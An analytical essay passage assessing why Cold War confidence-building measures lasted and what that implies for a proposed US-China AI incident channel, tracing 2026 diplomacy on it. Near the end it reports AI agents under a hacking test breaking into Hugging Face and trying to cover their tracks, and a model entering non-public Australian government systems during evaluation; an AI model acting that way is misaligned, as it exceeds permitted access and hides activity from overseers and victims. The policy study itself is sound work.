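| Hotline (1963) | Yes | Rare, mostly in crises | Probably cleared up a misunderstanding in 1967 | What leaders chose to write | Both, about equally | Has not ended |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Yes | Reviews in most years to 2021; unclear since | Best evidence is from the 1980s; little sign after 2014 | Little that crews could not already see | Mostly the side doing the harassing | Reviews interrupted |
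| European exercise notices (1975 on) | Nominal | Selective, then full, then evaded | Plausible at best | Size, place and date of exercises | The more secretive side | Russia stopped complying without leaving |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Yes | Constant traffic to 2023, presumably less since | Plausible | Whatever other agreements required | Both | Has not ended |
| US-Soviet launch notices (1988) | Yes | Probably continuing | Plausible, probably small | Date, launch area and impact area | Both, slightly | Has not ended |
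| India-Pakistan site lists (1988) | Yes | Every year since 1992 | Not established | Coordinates of nuclear sites | Both, slightly | Has not ended |
| Open Skies (1992) | For 32 states | No flights over Russia or the United States | Some, for states without satellites | Photographs of whole countries | The more secretive side | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| US-China naval talks and rules (1998, 2014) | Yes | Cancelled in several crises; active in 2026 | Little sign of any | Very little | China, as its leaders see it | Suspended, then resumed |
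| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Never took effect | None | None | Live early-warning data, had it opened | Both | Talks failed over missile defence, money and liability |
| India-Pakistan missile notices (2005) | Yes | Uneven | Plausible | Dates of missile tests | Both, slightly | Has not ended |
| NATO-Russia radar sharing (2011) | No | Three years | Not established | Air traffic near borders | Both; expensive | Closed after Crimea |

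Two of these entries rest on evidence from the past few years. The US-China working group on naval safety met in Hawaii in late May 2026, about two weeks after the American president visited China, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026). Indian and Pakistani officials interviewed by Alberque and colleagues between 2022 and 2025 each complained that the other country had failed to announce some of its missile tests. Therefore, not every launch had a notice like Pakistan's well-documented one of August 2019.

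### Why some measures last

Shared fear of an accident could explain nearly every measure that lasted. It helped persuade the Soviet navy to negotiate in 1970, and it was still a reason to keep launch notices going in 2023. But it was also one reason both governments wanted the Joint Data Exchange Center after the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, and the centre never opened. Fear can start negotiations without being enough to finish them. Its absence does seem to matter, though. Redden and Saunders observed in 2012 that clashes between American and Chinese forces had led to the loss of far fewer lives and aircraft than US-Soviet clashes and were much less likely to spread, which made the risk easier for China to tolerate.

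Equal obligations are a poor guide to whether a measure is robust, because the same duty can burden two states very differently. Open Skies balanced the flights between each pair of countries, but the United States still left, complaining that Russia gained more. Where the burdens were about equal, as with the exchange of lists of nuclear sites, they were also tiny, so it is hard to tell whether their equality or their small size kept the exchange going.

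Privacy makes it easier to settle complaints, since an admiral can admit a fault without publicity, but it does not guarantee that a measure will last. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reached its fiftieth anniversary in 2022 with hardly any public celebration, which Winkler thought might not be a bad thing. The US-China naval talks are also private, yet China has cancelled them repeatedly. Launch notices under the Hague Code are confidential too, and Russia stopped sending them in 2008.

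Professional contact and routine use don't predict survival well either. Open Skies crews spent days together, and American and Chinese officers have met up to 40 times in a year. Doshi (2020), in a memo for the Brookings Institution, judged that three separate series of annual US-China talks had produced little of substance. The United States and Russia exchanged about 2,000 messages under New START in 2022, but Russia stopped sending its share in February 2023. Indian and Pakistani diplomats need to exchange their lists only once a year, and leaders have rarely used the Washington-Moscow hotline in earnest, yet both arrangements have lasted for decades. Contact and routine use probably do make a measure work better while it lasts.

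The arrangements that have run with the fewest interruptions are all cheap, while those that needed special aircraft, joint centres or radar links have closed or shrunk. Russia and China's 2009 agreement to notify each other of launches requires especially little of them. According to Alberque and colleagues, it covers only launches towards the other country and allows two exceptions a year. But cheap measures also stop working at times, as when China has refused telephone calls.

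Some measures may also have lasted because they were separate from treaties that limited weapons. While drafting the START treaty, American and Soviet officials took out two sets of notices and made them separate agreements. The first, in 1988, covered launch notices. The second, in 1989, required 14 days' warning of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Both remain in force. The notices that stayed in the treaty, such as those for missiles carrying objects into space, lapsed with it in 2009. When New START expired in February 2026, so did a pledge not to interfere with the satellites each side uses to watch the other, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). Keeping that pledge required little of either side, but it lapsed because it was part of a treaty that limited weapons.

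The measures that survived, then, are typically cheap, protect the side carrying them out and have their own legal basis. But with only eleven cases and known outcomes, almost any analyst could find some combination of features that fits. According to Alberque and colleagues, launch notices can succeed only if both sides worry about each other's missiles, want to avoid unnecessary escalation, prefer predictability to secrecy and have officers who are willing to do the work. Most of these conditions describe what the governments wanted before they signed anything.

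### States sign what they already want

Governments seldom spend months negotiating an agreement they expect to break. By 1972 neither the American nor the Soviet navy was gaining much from collisions, and in 1988 neither side wanted the other to mistake a missile test for an attack. These measures were therefore more likely to last than a measure imposed on reluctant rivals would be.

Measures that states refused or never carried out are easy to overlook because they have no record to study. China has avoided negotiating launch notices with the United States, possibly because it fears that American intelligence would learn from them when to watch. India and China agreed in 2006 to set up a hotline between their heads of government, but it still does not work. India has also sought a line between the two armies' operations staffs since 2012, without success. Even when states reach an agreement,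 they leave out terms they object to. In 1972 the US Navy refused fixed distances between ships and kept submarines out of the agreement with the Soviet Union, so it is unknown whether the two sides would have obeyed rules on either.

Counting only signed measures can greatly raise the survival rate. Suppose two rivals discuss 40 measures, sign the 10 that suit them both and keep 9 of those for thirty years. The survival rate is 90 per cent among the measures they signed, but about 23 per cent among all those they discussed. A planner can't simply use the 90 per cent to estimate whether a new measure would last between other rivals with different interests.

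### Depth of cooperation

For decades after 1945, most scholars of international relations paid little attention to whether states kept their agreements, because the dominant realist school expected power to matter far more than law. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes how interest in the subject revived. One group of researchers, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states keep most of their agreements with little threat of punishment. They argued that states usually fall short because of vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and that governments do better to respond by consulting than by retaliating.

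Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the lesson others drew from it. They compared that reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play, so a low number of mistakes means little without knowing how hard the music was.

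Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth of cooperation by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and could agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, both countries gain more from keeping the agreement, but the gain from cheating rises faster. In their model, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A researcher who saw only the small cuts would find excellent compliance and hardly any punishment, and might wrongly conclude that countries would comply equally well with large cuts.

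Arms control fits this fairly well. The first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms, in 1972, froze American land-based launchers when the United States was building none. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The most ambitious earlier agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, also had the most cheating. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent and the battleship *Yamato* by 95 per cent. Vague wording in the treaty is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The treaties of 1987 to 1991 did cut forces deeply, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these are real exceptions, because the Soviet system whose behaviour they would have changed was disappearing.

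Confidence-building measures are mostly shallow by this standard. A launch notice requires one message about an event that the rival would detect anyway, and the 1972 agreement's rules for ships largely restated existing ones. While New START was in force, the United States and Russia had both deep and shallow commitments to each other. The treaty's inspections, 18 a year, stopped during the pandemic and never restarted. Russia stopped sharing data and sending most notifications in 2023, and the limits on warheads expired in 2026. The launch notices, which required the least, probably continue.

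One reply is that some failures really are administrative, as the Chayeses would expect. Norway's warning about its research rocket got lost between Russian offices, and the threat of punishment would not have prevented that. Another is that compliance depends on how the rules are designed. For more than twenty years, tanker crews dumped far more oil at sea than the law allowed. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day, so punishment mattered too. But inspectors could also detect a missing tank far more easily than a discharge at night. Launch notices are similarly easy to check, because a rival's satellites would usually detect an unannounced launch.

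The most important reply comes from their own definition of depth, which is strictly the share of the available joint benefit that an agreement captures. In practice, they substitute how far the agreement moves states from their normal behaviour. The two go together for tariffs but may not for a launch notice, because a small change in behaviour could remove most of the danger that a test causes. Their argument concerns treaties that reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or weapons, and they mention the hotline as valuable but of a different kind. So a shallow measure can be well worth having, but its good compliance record still doesn't show that states would carry out a demanding one.

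An agreement's depth can also change after it is signed. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies both wanted fewer collisions, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement required little beyond that. But in 1983 some Soviet captains evidently wanted to interfere with the search for the Korean airliner, and they stopped after a complaint. The agreement may therefore have restrained them even though it looked shallow when it was signed, which is a better argument for it than its age.

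### Tension is not structure

The measures that survived lasted through more than one swing in relations between Washington and Moscow, from summits to near-total hostility and back. But the conditions they survived varied less than this suggests, because the two sides' incentives changed far less than their relations did. From about the late 1960s, both had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, and both would have lost almost everything in an accidental war.

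An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a government loses 1 unit by sending a launch notice and would lose 10,000 if a rival misread a test. In a friendly year, the chance of a misreading without notice is one in 1,000, so the notice is worth 10 units to the sender. In a hostile year, the chance is one in 100, and the notice is worth 100. The government sends the notice in both years and has more reason to in the hostile one. Now suppose secrecy about the test is worth 500 units, perhaps because the missile is new and the rival could learn to defeat it. The government then withholds the notice in both years. Seeing it send notices through the earlier hostile year would not have shown that it would stop when secrecy became this valuable.

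A measure that protects the sender against misreading can therefore generally be expected to survive tension. Its survival is weak evidence that similar measures would last in a race where secrecy or speed is very valuable. Alberque and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the history of launch notices: the military value of a notice, and the armed forces' understanding of it, matter more than the state of international relations.

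The Soviet refusal of overflights in 1955 may be one of the few examples of how a superpower treated a confidence-building measure under different incentives. The Soviet Union then relied on secrecy to protect a small bomber force. Moscow accepted a more limited form of overflight in 1992, when it had a secure force and less to hide. This is only one case, and much else had changed by then, including the government in Moscow. Because the Soviet Union refused, the case also can't show how overflights would have worked in 1955.

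The joint warning centre of 2000 is a weaker example. Russia worried that American missile defences might one day weaken its ability to retaliate. The payoffs seemed to be shifting, at least to Russia, and the measure failed.

The comparison with China separates the effect of good relations from the effect of incentives more clearly. When Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012, American and Chinese forces were patrolling against pirates in the same waters, exchanging port visits and holding joint exercises, a level of cooperation that the US and Soviet navies never reached during the Cold War. Relations were much better than they had been with the Soviet Union, yet safety rules worked less well near the Chinese coast because China wanted the American patrols there to stop. If good relations made these measures work, the rules should have worked better with China.

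The distinction between mistrust and changed payoffs has limits. In a game like the stag hunt, a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, so a measure's survival through deep mistrust is some evidence that it is robust. Prolonged tension can also change payoffs. Leaders in 1983 may have thought the advantage of striking first was growing, as new American missiles in Europe shortened the warning time. But no US-Soviet measure was tested in a period when one side expected to win outright by getting ahead.

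### How much survival should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of what survival is worth. Take a measure that is equally likely to be robust, meaning that it would give acceptable results under any plausible race structure, or merely cheap, meaning that it continues because ending it would gain nobody anything. Suppose a robust measure has a 0.9 chance of lasting for several decades and a merely cheap one has a 0.8 chance. These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to argue for a much wider gap, since a cheap measure is so easy to keep. If the measure survives, the probability that it is robust becomes:

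(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

A robust measure lapses with probability 0.1 and an undemanding one with probability 0.2, so decades of survival have raised the estimated probability that the measure is robust only from 50 per cent to 53. A lapse would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to 33 per cent. It would take about six independent survivals to cancel one lapse.

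The hotline, the naval agreement and the launch notices involve the same two governments over much the same years, with the same reasons to fear an accident, so their survival is closer to one observation than to several. Five surviving measures would raise the estimate to about 64 per cent if they were independent, but these raise it by less.

Survival is even weaker evidence of robustness if the list includes a measure that works well, but only while both sides fear an accidental war. If they feared it throughout, such a measure would have had the same 0.9 probability of surviving as a robust one, so no length of survival could distinguish the two.

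Changed conduct after a complaint is better evidence of robustness than long survival, because a measure that exists only on paper would seldom produce it. Suppose a robust measure has a 60 per cent chance of leaving at least one clear case on record, and a merely undemanding one has a 20 per cent chance. A single case then raises the estimated probability that a measure is robust from 50 to 75 per cent. This assumes reliable witnesses, however, and the accounts of 1983 all come from Americans who had worked with the agreement. If friendly witnesses would report such a case for an undemanding measure 40 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent. The case also comes from a period when both navies wanted to avoid a battle. After 2014, when Russian commanders seem to have had different aims, similar complaints achieved little.

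Other kinds of evidence could help, and some of it may sit in archives:

- logs showing that a warning crew dismissed an alarm because it had a notice, which would connect a particular message to a particular danger
- comparisons between behaviour that the rules cover and similar behaviour that they don't, such as encounters on the high seas and in disputed coastal waters
- cases in which a government kept to a measure when breaking it would have brought a clear gain
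- forecasts that analysts made before the outcome was known.

Doshi made a forecast of this kind in November 2020, when he was cautiously optimistic about China's use of its military channels with the United States. He reasoned that China's armed forces had fewer weaknesses to hide, that Xi Jinping had firmer control over them, and that Beijing had indicated it would stop letting political quarrels interrupt military contacts. In August 2022, China cancelled a set of those contacts over Taiwan. Doshi had also named a remaining obstacle, China's use of dangerous intercepts to deter American operations near its coast. The channels failed even after the other obstacles eased, which suggests that this one mattered more, but the quarrel over Taiwan was also unusually severe.

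### When safety measures add to the danger

Long survival is a weak reason to adopt a measure, and relying on it can do harm even when the measure takes little effort. Advance notice of a missile test, for example, can lead the recipient to relax at the wrong moment. The India-Pakistan agreement lets a country launch several missiles within one five-day window, and Alberque and colleagues warn that this could deepen fears of a surprise attack combined with a test. A crew that expects three test missiles may take a little longer to worry about a fourth, and a missile takes only a few minutes to fly between the two countries.

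Safety rules can also encourage the activity they make safer. Suppose a navy sends 100 patrols a year near a rival's coast, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision, so it can expect one collision every ten years. New rules halve the risk of each patrol, which reduces this to one every twenty years if the navy still sends 100. But if the navy decides that patrols are now safe enough to send 250, it can expect a collision every eight years, and the rules will have made collisions more frequent.

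Chinese officials appear to reason in this way. According to Alberque and colleagues, one likely reason China avoids an agreement on launch notices is the fear that reducing risk would lead the United States to take more risks. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese were also wary of steps that might encourage or normalise what they see as provocation. It is unclear whether the rules of 2014 led to more American patrols. Even if they did, the two governments would disagree about whether that was harmful.

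Crisis lines carry a related danger, because a commander may take a risk assuming that someone can call the other side if it goes wrong. The other side may not answer, as American officials found in 2001. Frequent tests can show whether the equipment works, but not whether a leader will want to answer during a crisis.

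## Proposals for AI and the US-China incident channel

Researchers were adapting Cold War measures to AI several years before any government agreed to one. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked whether confidence-building measures could make accidental war less likely as rival armed forces adopted AI. They focused on weapons and command systems. Later proposals focused on general-purpose models trained by private companies, which changed who would have to send a warning.

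### Conduct rules for craft without crews

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the proposal closest to a Cold War measure, an international autonomous incidents agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) does for crewed ones. Their other suggestions included marking autonomous craft so that others could recognise them, keeping such craft out of certain areas, and promising that humans would control nuclear launches.

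The naval rules are hard to apply to autonomous systems because they rely on judgement. INCSEA's "well clear" rule lets the captain decide the distance, but a programmer needs a specific figure. Each navy would have to choose one, at least privately, for its own machines. If a navy published its figure, a rival could sail just outside that distance indefinitely, or cross it on purpose to test the machine's reaction. Horowitz and Scharre thought the best rules would be self-enforcing, so that neither side gained by breaking them.

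Machines could be easier to govern than people in one respect, because one software update could change the behaviour of a whole class of drones. A navy that accepts a complaint about a pilot has to discipline that pilot and hope the others take notice.

An encounter over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 showed the gap in the existing rules. According to the United States, two Russian Su-27 fighters harassed an MQ-9 Reaper drone for more than half an hour and dumped fuel on it several times before one of them hit its propeller. The operators then brought the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after a sharp manoeuvre. The Pentagon released video from the drone's camera, and the Russian defence minister recommended the pilots for decorations.

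On a strict reading, INCSEA did not protect the Reaper. Article I limits aircraft to "military manned heavier-than-air and lighter-than-air craft", and its definition of a warship requires a crew under naval discipline. American forces were already flying reconnaissance drones over Vietnam in 1972, so the negotiators may have chosen the word "manned" deliberately.

Harassing a drone is also less risky than harassing a crew. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. So removing the crew probably makes each incident less likely to start a war, but it gives a rival less reason to avoid incidents.

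The Reaper had a pilot at a console on land who could describe what the fighters had done. If a drone steered itself, its owners might not know why it had turned until engineers read its logs. In that case, they could not make a convincing complaint or answer one quickly.

### The OpenAI-Berkeley workshop

In January 2023 the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on measures for general-purpose models. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list six:

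- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and systems, covering their intended uses, limits and test results
- watermarks and other ways of tracing where content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make a model misbehave
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The first two proposals come directly from the Cold War, and the exercises loosely resemble the observation of manoeuvres. Most of the proposals depend on companies, because companies hold the information. The superpowers in 1972 did not need private firms to tell them where their own destroyers were, but a government that wants to warn a rival about a runaway model may first have to learn about it from the developer.

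### A standing dialogue modelled on the naval talks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced two more detailed designs in 2026. The broader one, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, models the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The two countries would use it to agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, routinely share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what happened.

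The two governments would phase in a coordinating group, led by appointed representatives, to oversee several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA, would handle military AI in the physical world, so an encounter like the Reaper's would go to officers who already discuss ships and aircraft.

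Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side sees some value in taking part. The MMCA is an odd model for this, since China cancelled its meetings in several crises and the two sides long disagreed about what the talks were for. Agreeing on definitions first might avoid that disagreement. INCSEA's annual review is the stronger precedent for the fourth function, because complaints raised there sometimes changed behaviour, though mainly while both navies wanted fewer incidents.

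### A narrow channel for notifications

Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) proposes the second design, a line for officials to use when something has gone wrong. The paper's examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and spread them, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries.

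Elmgren and Koh find existing lines inadequate in four ways. They are too slow, since a call on the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice. The people who answer lack the expertise to judge a technical report. The two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. And China has left the lines unanswered or unusable in past disputes.

The proposed channel would carry only technical facts about incidents, and neither side would have to send anything. It would cover shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Intelligence, arguments about blame and clearly hostile acts by a state would go elsewhere. Routine messages in quiet periods would keep the line working.

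In this design, an incident is a discrete event that requires "an urgent large-scale response" and in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. A three-tier framework would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty.

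The State Department would lead the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and an AI center could copy its staffing, with a diplomat as director and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the leading AI regulator, or the regulator could take charge itself.

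| Feature | Cold War precedent | How well the precedent supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical facts only | Launch notices of 1988 | Fairly well, though radar can check a launch notice |
| Routine messages | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Well for keeping a line working; Russia still withheld messages in 2023 |
| Voluntary, with no limits on AI | Hague Code of Conduct | Many states joined, but compliance was uneven |
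| Shared risks, such as loss of control | Duty of 1971 to report accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents | Little public evidence of use |
| Formal recognition and renewal | INCSEA and the 1988 notices | Both stayed in force, which does not show that they reduced danger |
| Review after an incident | INCSEA's annual meetings | Best evidence from the 1980s, little after 2014 |
| Civilian hosts | American risk reduction centre | Mixed |

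The lesson that civilian bodies should host the channel is the least certain of these. Elmgren and Koh argue that military bodies are especially likely to lose contact during a political dispute, and the US-China record supports them. But Winkler credits INCSEA's durability partly to naval officers dealing directly with each other rather than through diplomats, and Norway's 1995 rocket warning never got past a foreign ministry. A warning that reached the Chinese Foreign Ministry on a Saturday night could get stuck there too, so the regulator seems a safer host, provided it can also reach the armed forces.

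China might also demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear similar things, and they see signs that this is happening. The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials in both countries and contributed to an American executive order on oversight of leading models. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control". These are reasonable signs of concern, but a government can fear losing control of AI and still prefer not to tell its rival about its own accidents.

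### From Lima to Washington

The first agreement between US and Chinese leaders about AI and weapons came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The statement required no inspections or exchange of messages, so it is closer to a declaration of policy than to a hotline. It was also easy to agree on, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

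After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and said discussions would likely begin within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned guardrails, possibly including some on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These three descriptions of the talks differed, and the two sides did not formalise the dialogue at the time, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

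Relations over AI then worsened in some respects. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the charge groundless. Leading figures in American AI were also calling for slower development, and each government suspected a trick. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media called one of the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

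On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both accounts.

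| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

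The difference in names matters less than it might seem, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Neither the Chinese statement nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used it. If American officials had meant only machines that surpass people at nearly everything, the channel would have had almost nothing to cover in 2026.

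The omissions are more important. Neither passage defines an incident, names an office on either side, sets a deadline or obliges anyone to send a warning. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement was also loosely worded, but it required each side to report certain events immediately.

The agreement's narrow form suited Washington better than Beijing's earlier position did. The Russian outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that on 28 September a foreign journalist said China had favoured broad, multilateral rules on AI and asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether it was changing its mind. Guo did not answer directly, but repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. In Xinhua's Japanese account, he also described the dialogue as part of building a constructive and stable US-China relationship. Linking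 the dialogue to the wider relationship gives China a reason to take part while relations are good, but also makes the dialogue an obvious thing to suspend when they are not.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest preview of the next exchange in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list those topics.

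A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. The governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue either.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

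Bessent reported a further understanding on his return, and he gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that swerves towards a fighter would fall under the first version but almost certainly not the second. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

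The leaders talked about AI in November, but there is no public sign that officials held a separate session of the dialogue. They may have met in private, or the governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised. No published text specified staffing, thresholds or response. As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to establish an AI incident channel, but there was no public evidence that anyone could use it yet. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

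### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. Lim and Kok count the break-in among the cybersecurity incidents that made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent.

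Whether the United States should have told China depends on which description of the channel one uses. The break-in easily fits Bessent's description of a "serious incident" involving a country's own models. It fits his earlier wording, an incident that could threaten national security, less clearly because the victim was a private platform. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the break-in was discrete and unexpected and arguably endangered property, but it probably did not require an urgent large-scale response. It would probably have belonged in the channel's routine traffic rather than its emergency traffic.

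China would still have had some interest in a notice, because Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether the intruders had altered any files. But it is not obvious that Washington should have called Beijing about an American company's agents attacking another American company, especially while investigators were still working out what had happened.

The warning would have had to pass through several hands:

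1. OpenAI notices the intrusion and recognises its own agents.
2. OpenAI tells the American government, most likely through CAISI.
3. CAISI establishes the main facts, and the State Department approves a message.
4. The Chinese Foreign Ministry or the internet regulator receives the message.
5. That office alerts the people who run the affected systems, and tells the armed forces if there is any danger of their treating the intrusion as an attack.

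The American government controls only the middle of this chain. A government that gives notice of a missile test launches the missile itself and knows the date in advance. Nobody at OpenAI planned the break-in, so nobody could have given advance notice. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped and that this could cause confusion, but they would build the channel anyway because waiting for those systems to improve might take too long.

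Suppose the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba. Chinese engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers. The agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks, as spies would. If no message came from Washington, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect an American intelligence operation. But Washington would also send no message if OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in, or if its lawyers were still deciding what to tell the government.

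A reliable channel makes that silence more alarming. Suppose Chinese officials first put the chance of a deliberate American operation at 30 per cent and the chance of an accident at 70. They expect a notice within two days after 80 per cent of accidents, and a false notice, sent as cover, after 10 per cent of deliberate operations. If two days pass without a message, the probability of a deliberate operation rises to:

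(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If a notice arrives, the probability falls to about 5 per cent. Now suppose American companies are slow to report, and Chinese officials know that only 30 per cent of accidents are reported in time. Silence then raises the probability only to about 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an accident could look like an attack if a government advertises a dependable warning system while its companies report late or not at all.

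A notice would also have to be believable. An intelligence agency could blame a real operation on a runaway model, and the other side could not check that claim with radar, as it could a missile launch. The American message could include the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agents used and the accounts they took over, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own records. A match would confirm that the sender knew about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident. These details would also reveal how capable the model was, and perhaps a security flaw that other systems shared.

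Excluding hostile acts by states does not solve this problem. In the first hours, nobody on the receiving side knows whether the intrusion is hostile, and the purpose of the notice is to tell them. The rule can work only if the sender applies it, because the sender is more likely to know.

An AI model has already caused a cross-border incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. China would have had more reason to suspect one if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems.

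### Doubts about the channel

*Call me maybe*, a short investigation by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, finds a clear account of how hotlines are supposed to help prevent wars but little empirical evidence that they do. It also points out that the most important pairs of rivals already have hotlines, and concludes that new ones are an unlikely target for effective philanthropy. That doesn't fully settle whether governments should set them up, since they can do so cheaply without a donor. But the lack of evidence weakens any claim that the AI channel will work because the Cold War hotlines did.

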